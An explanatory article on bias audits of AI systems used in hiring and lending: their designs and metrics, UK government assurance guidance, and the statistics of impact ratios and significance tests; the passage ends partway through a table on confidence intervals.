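# Bias audits of AI systems: what they can verify about racial and gender bias, and their limits

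## What is a bias audit of an AI system?

A bias audit tests whether an AI system treats people of different races, genders or other groups differently. The system may sort job applications, score borrowers, match faces or write text. An auditor collects the system's inputs and outputs, divides the cases by group and compares the results. Academics, journalists and regulators have exposed biased outcomes this way in hiring, tenant screening, child welfare and criminal justice, as Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Outsider Oversight*. A 2021 New York City law bars employers there from using an automated tool to screen applicants unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) added detail to the law's requirements in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*.

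The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) lists the bias audit as one technique of AI assurance, alongside risk assessment, compliance audit and formal verification. AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. Someone collects data on how the system behaves, judges the data against a benchmark such as a technical standard, and reports the result to the people who have to decide whether to rely on the system. A bias audit, as the government defines it, examines a system's "inputs and outputs" to determine whether the data fed in, or the resulting decision or classification, shows "unfair bias".

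The government illustrates the technique with an imagined company that has built an AI system to sift job candidates. An outside auditor agrees the scope of the work with the company's staff, obtains data and access to the system, and measures which candidates it passes. The auditor finds that the system favours candidates who live in a certain area. The system has no data on ethnicity, but home addresses may correlate with ethnicity, age or disability, which are protected characteristics, attributes on which UK equality law forbids discrimination. If they do, the address is a proxy, a piece of information that correlates with a protected characteristic but is not itself one.

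### Training data, outputs and decisions

The auditor in that example examined the system's outputs. An auditor can also examine the training data, which is the set of records the system learned from, or the decisions people make after seeing the output. Bias at one of these levels does not necessarily appear at the others.

Bias in an AI system can begin in its training data. *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives the example of a bank that uses records of past borrowers to build a system for approving or rejecting loans. In testing, the bank finds that the system gives women lower credit scores. One possible cause is that the records contain few women. The model then fits the patterns that predict repayment among men, and may underestimate how likely women are to repay, even if the women in the records repaid more reliably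 than men. Another possible cause is that loan officers used to turn women down out of prejudice and the model has learned to do the same. An auditor would therefore count the women in the data and ask who made the past decisions and how.

The ICO warns against relying on deleting the gender column to prevent discrimination. In a sector where more women than men work part-time, a model that uses working hours to recommend redundancies may discriminate by gender even without data on anyone's gender.

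To audit a system's outputs, the auditor compares the scores, labels or rankings it gives to each group. This does not necessarily require access to the inside of the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, pushing some towards large gaps between two groups and others towards small ones. They then trained other neural networks as auditors to estimate each classifier's gap from between 4 and 100 queries and the responses to them. The number of queries and the size of the auditing network mattered more than access to the classifier's internal layers. The classifiers had only five inputs and were much simpler than a commercial hiring product, but the result is what one would expect, because the gap is a difference between average outputs and can be estimated more precisely from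 more outputs.

An audit of a system's outputs can miss bias in the final decisions, because people do not always follow the system's recommendations. Suppose a tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, and managers then interview all 50 recommended men but only 40 of the recommended women. An audit of the outputs would find no difference in recommendation rates. In *Assessing AI*, a survey of audit methods for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) writes that discretion in how people apply a system's recommendations can introduce new biases.

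Real audits sometimes mix the two levels. New York's rule lets the auditor count either the people to whom the tool assigns a classification or the people who move forward in the hiring process. Its example of the second is a group of applicants whom an employer picks for interviews "after use of" the tool, so that count may reflect both the tool's recommendations and the recruiters' own choices.

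### First-, second- and third-party audits

A first-party audit is one that a company carries out on its own product. Sources differ on what counts as a second-party or third-party audit. In the convention that Raji and colleagues describe, a second-party audit is done by or for the other party to a contract, as when a public body that is buying an AI product checks it for bias or hires someone to check it. A third-party audit is done by an ostensibly independent body, engaged for the purpose and usually working to existing standards. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on audit policy in the European Union, classes contractors hired by the developer as second-party auditors, and only an organisation that has no contract with the developer as a third party.

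By that stricter definition, the auditor in the British recruitment example seems to be a second party, though the government uses the term "third-party". The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses the term just as loosely, to include firms that sell assurance services to companies without the skills in house. The stricter definition also includes academics and campaign groups who study a system from outside, with no contract and often no privileged access. Raji and colleagues value that work highly but note that it does not conventionally count as auditing.

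Readers can learn more about an audit from the arrangement between the auditor and the company than from the audit's label. Bogen suggests asking how much the company controls which systems the auditor examines and what questions the auditor may ask, whether anyone discloses the findings, and whether the auditor has an interest in a long relationship with the company.

### Two ways to run the comparison

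Auditors can choose between two basic designs. One, the outcome audit, compares a system's recorded outputs for real people across groups. The auditor might take a year of applications, find or estimate each applicant's race and sex, and calculate how often the tool passed members of each group. This design's strength is that it describes what happened to actual applicants. Its weakness is that the groups may differ in experience, qualifications or the jobs they applied for, and comparing outcomes alone does not separate the effects of those differences from the effects of how the tool treats each group. It also depends on knowing which group each person belongs to. In one of New York's worked examples, the auditor has to leave out 250 people because their sex or race is unknown.

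A paired-input test submits the same case twice, changing only a signal of race or gender. For example, an auditor might submit one CV under a name common among white women and again under a name common among Black women, then compare the scores. Bogen traces tests of this kind to field studies of housing discrimination, which used controlled experiments to test whether housing providers turned people away or offered them different terms because of a protected characteristic. Since everything else in each pair is identical, a consistent difference across many pairs is evidence that the name caused it. One pair is not enough, because trivial changes in wording can change a language model's output.

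The two designs can produce different results for the same system. A paired test that changed only the name on a CV would not detect that the recruitment tool favours one area, because both copies would have the same address. An outcome audit could detect the effect if the favoured area and the other areas differ in their ethnic make-up. In another case, a tool might mark down one group's names while that group's applicants happen to be better qualified. The overall pass rates may then be level, and only the paired test would show the penalty.

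### The basic measures

Most audits report their findings as a few simple ratios. Suppose a hiring tool screens 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and someone later determines which of them were suitable for the job.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, and the tool selects them | 40 | 24 |
| Suitable, but the tool rejects them | 10 | 16 |
| Unsuitable, but the tool selects them | 10 | 6 |
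| Unsuitable, and the tool rejects them | 40 | 54 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

- The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome. The tool selects 50 people from group A and 30 from group B, so the rates are 50% and 30%.
- The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For group B it is 30 / 50, or 0.6.
- The false positive rate is the share of true negatives, here the unsuitable applicants, that the system wrongly labels positive. It is 10 / 50, or 20%, in group A and 6 / 60, or 10%, in group B.
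- The false negative rate is the share of true positives, here the suitable applicants, that the system wrongly labels negative. It is 10 / 50, or 20%, in group A and 16 / 40, or 40%, in group B.
- Precision is the share of the people whom the system labels positive who really are positive. It is 40 / 50 in group A and 24 / 30 in group B, which is 80% in both.

Some researchers compare groups using a difference instead of a ratio. Goyal and colleagues estimated a "fairness gap", which is the absolute difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. For the yes-or-no selections in the table, the gap would be 20 percentage points.

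In the United States, an impact ratio of 0.6 would fall short of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in employment practice under which any ratio below 0.8 warrants scrutiny. The rule's official standing is now in doubt because the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has proposed rescinding the guidelines behind it, as Maurer (2026) reports in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*.

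This tool treats the two groups equally by one measure but not by another. Its recommendations are equally reliable for both groups, with a precision of 80% in each, but it is twice as likely to reject suitable people from group B as from group A. Some fairness measures conflict, so that no system can satisfy all of them at once.

The measures also differ in the data they require. To calculate selection rates and impact ratios, an auditor needs only to know who applied, which group they belong to and whom the tool selected. Precision also requires knowing how the selected applicants did in the job. False positive and false negative rates require knowing, in addition, how the rejected applicants would have done, which an employer rarely learns. New York's rule requires selection rates and impact ratios but not error rates.

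Knowing what "positive" means in a given system helps readers interpret its error rates. In hiring, a positive result favors the applicant, so false negatives are the errors that harm applicants. When police search for a suspect's face, a positive is a match, and a false positive can put the wrong person under suspicion.

### Allocation and description

All of these measures concern allocation, meaning who gets the interview, the loan or the flat. The ICO likewise describes the field of "algorithmic fairness" as a statistical approach to how classifications and predictions distribute resources and opportunities. A system that writes text can also produce stereotyped content. Asked for references for two equally good employees, a language model might call the man decisive and the woman helpful. Neither has lost a job as a result, so there is no selection rate to calculate. An auditor has to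 compare the descriptions themselves, for instance by counting which adjectives the model attaches to each group. Stereotyped content may also affect allocation if a manager uses those references to choose whom to promote.

### A disparity is not yet unfair bias

A disparity is a measured difference between groups, whether or not it is unfair or unlawful. The 20-point gap in the table is a disparity. To call it unfair bias, someone has to explain where it comes from and why nothing justifies it.

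The table shows 50 suitable applicants in group A and 40 in group B. A tool that made no mistakes would select exactly those people, and the gap would be 10 points. So half of the actual gap reflects the mix of applicants, and the other half comes from the tool's errors, which fall more heavily on group B. The first half may also reflect bias. If "suitable" means that past managers gave similar people good ratings, and those managers underrated group B, then the label already contains their prejudice, and this calculation will not reveal it.

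The size of the gap also does not determine whether it is lawful. In the ICO's example, the bank's lower scores for women put women at a disadvantage and so appear discriminatory, but they may still be lawful if using the system is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Judging that requires evidence about the bank's aims and alternatives, which a comparison of scores does not provide. The UK government observed in 2024 that most bias audits measure "purely technical or statistical notions of fairness". Such audits can report a disparity, but they do not establish whether it is unfair, which the government's own definition requires them to do.

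## Where does UK government guidance place bias audits among other assurance techniques?

UK government guidance treats the bias audit as one technique among several and advises organisations to combine them. Some techniques suit questions that call for judgment, such as what harm a system might do in future, while others suit questions that can be settled by measurement or proof. A bias audit involves both kinds of question, because an auditor can measure a disparity but has to judge whether it is unfair. The government or its staff published seven documents relevant to bias audits between 2021 and 2025. None of them sets a general limit on the size of a disparity or requires anyone to run a bias audit.

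### The 2021 spectrum

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government unit that later became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, described the main assurance techniques in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). People who buy or use an AI system often cannot check its supplier's claims, so they may trust a system that does not deserve it or reject one that does. Assurance should give them evidence they can understand.

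CDEI took its model from accounting, where an assurance engagement has five elements: three parties, an agreed subject matter, suitable criteria, enough good-quality evidence, and a conclusion. The parties are the organisation responsible, the practitioner who checks and the user who relies on the result. In a bias audit of a hiring tool, these might be the supplier, the auditor and the employer. The subject matter is the tool's selections, and the evidence is the record of who applied and who passed. The criteria are harder to supply. An auditor who finds that a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women needs a benchmark to judge whether that 10-point gap is too large.

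CDEI arranged the techniques on a spectrum, with impact assessment at one end. Impact assessment suits matters that are uncertain, ambiguous or not yet observable. Assessors have to use expertise and subjective judgment, though they can follow a standard process. For example, the Canadian government requires its departments to complete a questionnaire with 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation, and the answers determine an automated system's impact level.

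Formal verification, at the other end, uses mathematics to establish whether a system satisfies a stated requirement. It suits matters that people can measure objectively and with high certainty. CDEI considers it ineffective for anything ambiguous or subjective, such as fairness: "formal guarantees of fairness cannot be provided for an AI system's outputs".

That is right about fairness in general, but it is still possible to prove narrower properties. Suppose a lender's system approves everyone who has spent five years in their current job and ignores everything else, including sex. It is easy to prove that changing an applicant's recorded sex never changes the decision. But if 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants meet that condition, the impact ratio of their approval rates is 0.75, even though the proof is sound. Whether the rule is fair depends partly on whether five years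 in a job is a good reason to lend, which no proof about the system can establish.

The bias audit is fourth in CDEI's list of nine techniques, which begins with impact assessment and ends with formal verification. Counting how many men and women a tool selects belongs with the objective techniques, but deciding whether the difference is unfair takes human judgment. CDEI uses the question of whether a particular decision is "fair" in its context to illustrate open-ended risks, for which rules are not enough. Its example of a bias audit is Etiq AI, a software platform that lets data scientists and managers in insurance, lending and technology look for unintended bias in their own models, though software of this kind can only do the counting.

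### When to audit a system

In June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) launched the *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a collection of case studies that reuses most of CDEI's list. DSIT warns that including a case study does not mean the government endorses the technique or the company. A supplier therefore cannot cite its entry as proof that its bias audits are sound.

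DSIT also published a table showing when to use each technique across seven stages, from scoping to retirement. The table marks bias audits for development, deployment, and live operation and monitoring, but not for data gathering or for modelling and design. This is hard to reconcile with DSIT's definition, under which a bias audit also checks the input data for unfair bias. The bank in the earlier loan example could check its records as soon as it had collected them. If it waited until development, it might already have built a model on them and have to start again.

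A team could still examine its data early under another heading, since DSIT ticks impact assessment, compliance audit, certification and "other ongoing testing" at the data-gathering stage. But someone who read only the table might think that a bias audit is only for a model that is already being built.

### How the techniques compare

The UK government's 2024 introduction to AI assurance keeps CDEI's spectrum and illustrates six techniques with imagined companies. It has no separate entry for performance testing, but mentions it as a frequent part of conformity assessment and as a way to evaluate models. It recommends a smaller range of techniques for low-risk uses of AI and a more robust combination for high-risk ones.

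The government puts the question of whether a system "conforms with a particular legal requirement" at the objective end of the spectrum. That makes sense for a requirement such as completing a data protection impact assessment, because an auditor can see whether the document exists, but less sense for discrimination law, where the answer may depend on whether an employer can justify a rule.

The table below compares seven techniques. The questions and evidence follow the government's definitions and examples, and the last column shows what these imply for race and gender.

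| Technique | Question it answers | Evidence | What it can say about race and gender disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | What could go wrong? | Staff workshops, questionnaires, internal auditors' ratings | It can warn that a disparity is likely, but does not measure one |
| Impact assessment | What wider effects might the system have on people and the environment? | Questionnaires, consultation with the people affected | It can identify groups that may lose out before the system is in use, but this is a prediction |
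| Bias audit | Do the inputs or outputs show unfair bias? | Training data, and results broken down by group | It can measure a disparity, but the figures alone do not show that it is unfair |
| Compliance audit | Does the organisation follow its policies, regulations and the law? | Policies, records and working practices | It can show whether the organisation made the checks it was supposed to make, but a tool can produce a disparity even if everyone follows the rules |
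| Conformity assessment | Does the product meet specified requirements? | Tests, inspections and certificates | It covers disparities only if the requirements do |
| Performance testing | Does the system reach a set benchmark? | Results on test data, such as accuracy | It can reveal that the system works less well for one group, if the testers separate the results by group |
| Formal verification | Does the system satisfy a precise requirement? | Mathematical proof | It can prove a narrow property, for example that changing the recorded sex never changes a score, but not that the outcomes are fair |

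In the government's example of formal verification, a bank has updated an AI model that assesses mortgage applications. Consultants use mathematical methods to check whether the update satisfies key requirements, and report any errors. The check would not show whether the model turns down more Black applicants than white ones unless one of the requirements addressed this.

Performance testing is the technique closest to a bias audit, but one cannot replace the other. *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024), the UK government's guidance for employers who buy and use AI in hiring, shows why with a hypothetical example. An employer wants a tool that transcribes job interviews. The supplier claims it gets 97% of words right for native English speakers, and agrees to test it on recordings of both native and non-native speakers. The tool scores 95%, above the employer's 90% benchmark for human transcribers,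 and the employer goes ahead.

The 95% is an average, so accuracy could differ widely between groups. Suppose native speakers supply 80% of the words in the test, and the tool gets 97% of those right. It would still reach 95% overall if it got only 87% of the other speakers' words right (0.8 × 97 + 0.2 × 87 = 95), even though 87% is below the employer's own benchmark. A bias audit would report the two figures separately. First language often correlates with ethnicity, so the difference could matter for race as well. Elsewhere in the same guidance, the UK government describes a transcription tool whose developer discloses that it works less well for people whose first language is Spanish or Portuguese. In that example, the employer arranges for those interviews to be transcribed by hand.

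### Three recruitment examples

The UK government's examples of bias audits also show how much an audit leaves for people to decide. In the recruitment example from its 2024 introduction, the audit finds that the tool favours one area. The government says only that this "might" introduce bias. To find out whether the tool also treats ethnic groups differently, the auditor would need to know or estimate where applicants from each group live.

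Suppose the tool passes 60% of candidates from the favoured area and 40% of everyone else. If 30% of both white and Black applicants live in the favoured area, each group has a pass rate of 46% and there is no racial disparity. If half of the white applicants but only a tenth of the Black applicants live there, the pass rates are 50% and 42%, and the impact ratio is 0.84. The tool favours the area equally in both cases, so that finding alone does not show whether there is a racial disparity. Even in the second case, someone would have to ask whether the employer has a good reason for preferring local candidates, such as a job that involves being on call.

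The auditor in this example also recommends changes and helps the developers make them. That is useful to the company, but if the same auditor came back a year later, it would be checking some of its own work.

The other two examples come from the UK government's recruitment guidance, which defines a bias audit slightly differently. Under that definition, the auditor looks for "bias" in the inputs or outcomes, and the word "unfair" is left out. This is closer to what an auditor can measure, and it leaves the employer to decide what to do about the result.

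In one of them, an employer is thinking of buying a system that scores applicants on their CVs and cover letters, and asks the supplier for evidence of a bias audit. The audit covers sex, ethnicity, age and disability, and shows that the system may disadvantage disabled or neurodivergent applicants. The supplier discloses this, and the employer still buys the system but decides to have staff review the applications of people who declare a disability. The supplier promises to repeat the audit every six months.

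The audit does not show whether this is good enough. The arrangement protects only applicants who declare a disability. The employer tries to encourage them to do so by telling applicants about the AI and the alternative route, but some may still prefer not to, and the system will score them as before. The government does not give the size of the disadvantage or say what the audit found on sex and ethnicity.

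In the remaining example, an employer uses a tool that reviews job descriptions. The supplier repeats the bias audit every six months, after major updates, or both. After one update, the audit finds that fewer women are applying, and the supplier withdraws the update until it can find and fix the cause. This is cautious, but the audit has not shown that the update caused the fall. Fewer people of either sex may be applying. If 400 of 1,000 applicants were women before the update and 320 of 800 were women after it, the share of women would be 40% both times. The employer might also have advertised different jobs. The supplier could check whether the update was responsible by running the old and new versions side by side on similar vacancies.

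This example also shows that bias can arise before anyone applies. An auditor who looked only at selection rates would miss women who did not apply because an advert's wording put them off, since they would not be in the data.

Repeating audits makes sense because a result from one setting may not hold in another. The guidance describes an employer that pilots a system for ranking candidates and finds that it performs 20% worse than in the tests the supplier showed during procurement. The supplier suspects that the cause is how the employer labels its data. The results of a bias audit that used other employers' applicants could likewise fail to hold for this employer's. The guidance lists bias audits among its techniques for procurement and live operation, but not for the pilot stage. For the pilot, it tells employers to ask whether they have assessed the system for bias, but the techniques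 it suggests are performance testing, impact assessment and A/B testing, which compares two versions.

### Is some bias acceptable?

Auditors could avoid some of these difficulties if they had an agreed standard for what to measure and what result to accept. The UK government wrote in 2024 that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". It used the bias audit to show how standards can help, matching published documents to the questions an organisation might ask.

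| Question | Documents the government lists |
|---|---|
| What do "bias" and "fairness" mean here, and what is the audit trying to measure? | IEEE P7003, ISO/IEC TR 24027 |
| Which processes support fair innovation? | ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 |
| Which methods and metrics measure the bias? | ISO/IEC TR 24027, ISO/IEC TS 12791 |
| What result is acceptable for safe deployment, and "Is some bias acceptable?" | ISO/IEC TR 24027, ISO/IEC TS 12791 |

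ISO/IEC TR 24027 is a technical report on bias in AI systems, and ISO/IEC TS 12791 is a technical specification on treating unwanted bias in machine learning. The government lists both next to its question about acceptable bias, but does not answer the question or say that either document sets a limit. An organisation that followed the guidance would know where to look for a method, but would still have to decide for itself how much bias is acceptable.

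The British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, uses ISO/IEC 24027 in a commercial service that tests algorithms and datasets. According to the UK government's 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance, the standard gives BSI consistent ways to measure bias throughout a system's life. Consistent methods make audits easier to compare, but they don't help an employer decide whether an impact ratio of 0.84 is good enough.

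The government was aware that audits had become too narrowly statistical, so in 2024 DSIT and Innovate UK, a public funding agency, ran the Fairness Innovation Challenge to encourage "socio-technical" methods, which take account of the people and institutions around a system as well as the statistics. DSIT wanted the winners to work with regulators, and it awarded over £500,000 to four teams working on healthcare, recruitment, financial services and higher education. The challenge ended in March 2025 and the teams' solutions are now public. The government calls them innovative, but its account includes no evidence on whether they identify unfair bias more reliably than an ordinary statistical audit.

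### Audits inside government

Civil servants have since written more detailed advice for their own departments. In June 2025, the Cross-Government Testing Community, a network of people who test software in the public sector, released a trial version of an AI testing framework, Boban's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (2025). That September, the Central Digital and Data Office's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025) presented the framework as a shared baseline that any department can adapt.

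Boban distinguishes between testing, which produces evidence, evaluation, which interprets it, and assurance, which gives people confidence in the system. Other guidance tends to treat the three as one. On fairness, Boban advises conducting bias audits, testing the data for skew and checking outcomes against equality law. Boban also suggests looking for bias at the data stage, where DSIT's table has no tick. A team might record that its training data contains 70 men for every 30 women, or check that no group makes up less than 15% of the records.

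The framework includes sample results to show teams what to record. In one, the false negative rate is 5% for one group and 9% for another, which Boban calls "a disparity of 4%" (more exactly, 4 percentage points). In another, a system passes because no significant disparity exceeds 3%. These figures are illustrations, not official thresholds. A small difference in percentage points can also be a large ratio. At rates of 5% and 9%, the system makes this error almost twice as often for one group as for the other. Rates of 1% and 4% differ by only 3 points, but the error is four times as common in the second group.

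Boban comes closer than the 2024 introduction to answering whether some bias is acceptable. Under the framework, technical staff and policy or legal staff should both review the results, and if a disparity remains, someone should consciously sign it off and give the reasons. A department may therefore accept some disparity if it can explain why, but the framework does not specify which reasons are good enough. For high-risk systems, it suggests that departments may also need an external audit or formal verification before deployment.

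The UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* (2025), also for the public sector, gives more help with choosing a measure. It advises teams to decide what fairness means for each project. If a system flags fraudulent claims, equal error rates may matter most, because innocent people should face the same risk of accusation whatever their group. If a system gives access to research grants, proportional access may matter more.

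The framework names two possible metrics. Demographic parity means that every group has the same proportion of positive or negative outcomes. Equalised odds compares true and false positive rates across groups. The hiring tool in the earlier table of 200 applicants meets neither, since its selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate all differ between the two groups. Equalising the selection rates would not necessarily equalise the other two.

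An auditor also has to decide how finely to divide people into groups. The UK government warns that broad categories such as "White", "Black", "Asian" and "Other" can hide differences, and mentions Gypsy, Roma and Traveller communities. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 applicants recorded as white, but only 2 of the 20 among them who are Roma. An audit that measures only the category's 50% selection rate would miss the 10% rate for Roma applicants. Finer groups reveal more such cases, but each group contains fewer people, so its selection rate is less certain. They also require more personal data, and the framework acknowledges that collecting demographic information to find bias may reduce privacy.

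The framework requires teams that find bias to take steps to reduce the risk and severity of harm. It also recommends that teams consider commissioning an external evaluation, such as an audit. In *Building trust in data and AI* (2025), the Government Digital Service announced plans to publish an updated version of the framework in the first half of 2026.

### Can a buyer trust the auditor?

A company or department that commissions a bias audit often cannot tell whether the auditor is any good. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government estimated that AI assurance employed 12,500 people in the UK, but called the quality of the goods and services "currently unclear". Certificates in AI assurance exist, but none come from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. The government also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools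 may use metrics that could cause harm. That figure covers governance tools in general, so it does not measure how many bias audits are unsound.

DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute for AI, found that auditors must be able to evaluate a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance, and that every auditing role requires knowledge of regulation, ethics and the sector concerned. Firms mostly train their own auditors because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use. In a bias audit, dividing one selection rate by another is easy, but choosing the groups to compare and recognising a bad explanation for a gap require knowledge of the job and the law.

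Depending on the service, an auditor may also need the training data, the system's outputs, the algorithm and its settings, or records of how the company oversees the system. Companies may refuse to share this material because it is commercially confidential, or may never have stored it in a usable form. An auditor who receives only documents cannot calculate a selection rate unless the documents contain the counts.

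The government considered three remedies: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying processes such as a bias audit, and accrediting firms. Process certification would be the most direct way for a buyer to learn whether an auditor follows a recognised method for bias audits, but the government decided the market was not ready for it. The relevant standards are new and few firms have adopted them, certification can be slow and expensive, and auditors combine processes differently for each client. A certificate might also give the false impression that experts agree on best practice. The government chose to start with the profession instead.

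That work started in 2026. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reported the launch of an AI Assurance Consortium that June. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, leads the consortium's industry advisory group. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, chairs the consortium, whose other members include UKAS, BSI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. According to BCS's *AI assurance*, the consortium's first-year tasks include a voluntary code of ethics, a process for registering practitioners, a skills framework and a list of the information auditors need.

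The code, the skills framework and the work on information access were all still in progress when techUK published *One year on* (2026), ahead of a conference planned for 28 September 2026. techUK also noted the launch of a Centre for AI Measurement, led by the National Physical Laboratory, and argued that assurance claims are hard to verify or compare without common benchmarks and metrics. The consortium's tasks may improve auditors' conduct and their access to data, but BCS does not list setting an acceptable level of disparity among them.

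### Which documents bind anyone?

None of the seven documents makes bias audits compulsory, unlike New York City's law for employers that use automated hiring tools. The two roadmaps set out policy, the Portfolio collects examples, and the 2024 introduction explains concepts. The UK government tells employers not to treat its recruitment guidance as legal advice, and adds that no single technique is enough to make a system "assured". Boban describes the testing framework as "not a checklist or a rigid standard", although one of its aims is to set a minimum baseline of testing for public-sector systems that affect the public.

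The Data and AI Ethics Framework is harder to classify because it mixes advice with existing obligations. It restates that teams must comply with the Equality Act 2010 and the Public Sector Equality Duty, and that they must assess a project's effects on equality before deciding to start it, during the project and afterwards. There is no set form for recording this assessment, and the framework recommends the equality regulator's ten-step guide. A bias audit could supply evidence for the assessment, but the framework does not require one.

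The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard also requires central government departments, and arm's-length bodies that provide frontline services or regularly deal with the public, to publish information about the algorithmic tools they use in making decisions. Their records can include fairness metrics and the results of bias tests. The government recommends the standard to local councils but does not require them to use it. A council that buys a system to sort housing applications must consider its effects on equality, but it can meet the government's publication rules without releasing any figures on race or gender.

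A private employer is under even less pressure to run an audit. The Equality Act forbids it to discriminate, whether or not it uses AI, but the guidance does not require it to measure its hiring tool's selection rates. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised the wider law on AI in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), calling it "patchy and confused" and noting that no single body co-ordinates regulation. The committee also found that large technology companies are too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to identify the risks.

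## How does an audit of recorded decisions work?

In an outcome audit, the auditor checks a system's past decisions to see whether one group did worse than another by more than chance would explain. The arithmetic takes minutes, so most of the work is choosing which decisions to count, whom to compare and how large a difference matters. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) advises auditors to make these choices before they look at the data, because the stated error rates no longer hold if someone picks the test afterwards.

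### Choosing the decisions and the people

A tool's recommendations and the final decisions can show different disparities, so the auditor first has to say which the audit covers. In *Checklist for AI Auditing*, written for the European Data Protection Board, Galdon Clavell (2023) tells auditors to distinguish the trained model from the software around it and from the whole decision-making process.

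Under the EEOC (2024) guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, federal agencies don't usually expect an employer to examine each component of its selection process for a job if the total process shows no adverse impact. An employer whose interviewers offset a tool's bias could therefore escape scrutiny, whereas an auditor hired to examine the tool would start with the tool.

The auditor also has to decide whether to count people or applications. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied pymetrics records covering 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people. Pymetrics screens job applicants through online games and reused each person's results for 330 days, so two applications from the same person were not independent, although the usual significance test assumes they are. The researchers analysed each position separately, since pooling jobs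 can hide a disparity in one of them.

For each person, the auditor needs the date, the job, the score, the outcome and the version of the tool. Race and gender ideally come from the applicants themselves, but only 40% of the pymetrics applicants stated their race. An auditor can try to infer the missing data on race from names or addresses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's rules forbid this. When an auditor infers race, Huang and Hooker want the report to state the method and its expected accuracy.

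### The impact ratio and the z-test

Suppose a tool has screened 500 applicants for one job. It recommended 200 of the 400 white applicants and 38 of the 100 Black applicants, so the selection rates are 50% and 38%. Write s₁ and n₁ for the selection rate and number of applicants in the less selected group, and s₂ and n₂ for the most selected group. Then:

Impact ratio = s₁ / s₂ = 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76

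This ratio is below 0.8, so it fails the four-fifths rule. The rule's legal footing weakened further in June 2026, when the US Justice Department concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), that opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still face disparate impact claims. Auditors can calculate the ratio regardless of the rule's legal status.

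The ratio takes no account of luck. For that, auditors can use a two-sample pooled-proportion z-test. It starts by assuming that the tool is equally likely to recommend members of either group, and estimates that common rate by pooling everyone:

p = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) / (n₁ + n₂) = (38 + 200) / 500 = 0.476

It then divides the observed gap by the gap that chance would typically produce:

z = (s₂ − s₁) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)] = 0.12 / 0.056 ≈ 2.15

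If the groups had equal chances, z would be above 1.96 or below -1.96 only about 5% of the time, so a z of 2.15 is statistically significant at the usual level. Bommasani and colleagues count a disparity as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96, and this example meets both conditions.

Even if a tool gives the same applicant the same score every time, chance affects the results because it affects who applies. The 12-point gap is a fact about these 500 people, so an employer who only wants to know what happened to them needs no statistical test, but the test matters when someone wants to know how the tool would treat other applicants like them.

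### Small groups

If every number is halved, the tool recommends 100 of 200 white applicants and 19 of 50 Black applicants. The impact ratio is still 0.76, but z falls to about 1.52, so the disparity is no longer statistically significant. The tool could be treating people exactly as before, but the auditor has less evidence.

In small groups, even a very low impact ratio can fall short of statistical significance. If a tool recommends 8 of 15 white applicants and 3 of 15 Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.375, but z is only 1.89. With so few people, the z-test is only a rough approximation, and an exact test would be safer. Under the EEOC guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and isn't significant, but an agency may then look at a longer period or at results from the same procedure used in similar circumstances elsewhere.

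A test's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real disparity. If the tool's long-run selection rates are 50% and 38%, the halved audit has only about a one in three chance of reaching significance, and the full audit has about a 58% chance. To reach 80% power, a common target, the auditor would need roughly 670 white and 168 Black applicants.

Adding only white applicants would not solve the problem. With 50 Black applicants and the same two selection rates, z could never exceed about 1.70, even with records for a million white applicants. The size of the smaller group limits what the audit can detect, which matters because the people most in need of protection are often in small groups.

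Large samples cause the opposite problem. If a tool recommends 50% of 200,000 white applicants and 49% of 50,000 Black applicants, z is about 4 but the impact ratio is 0.98. The gap is almost certainly real, but many people would consider it too small to matter.

An auditor who tests many jobs or groups will also get some false alarms. In the pymetrics data, Bommasani and colleagues tested 748 positions for adverse impact on Hispanic applicants, and 6.1% met both conditions. After they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions, only 0.8% did. The correction makes each flag more reliable but real disparities easier to miss, so positions that aren't flagged may still be unfair.

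### What a confidence interval adds

A confidence interval gives a range of underlying values reasonably compatible with the data. An auditor can calculate one for an impact ratio from the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is approximately √[(1 − s₁)/(n₁s₁) + (1 − s₂)/(n₂s₂)].

| | Full example | Halved example |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants recommended | 200 of 400 | 100 of 200 |
| Black applicants recommended | 38 of 100 | 19 of 50 |
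| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.76 |
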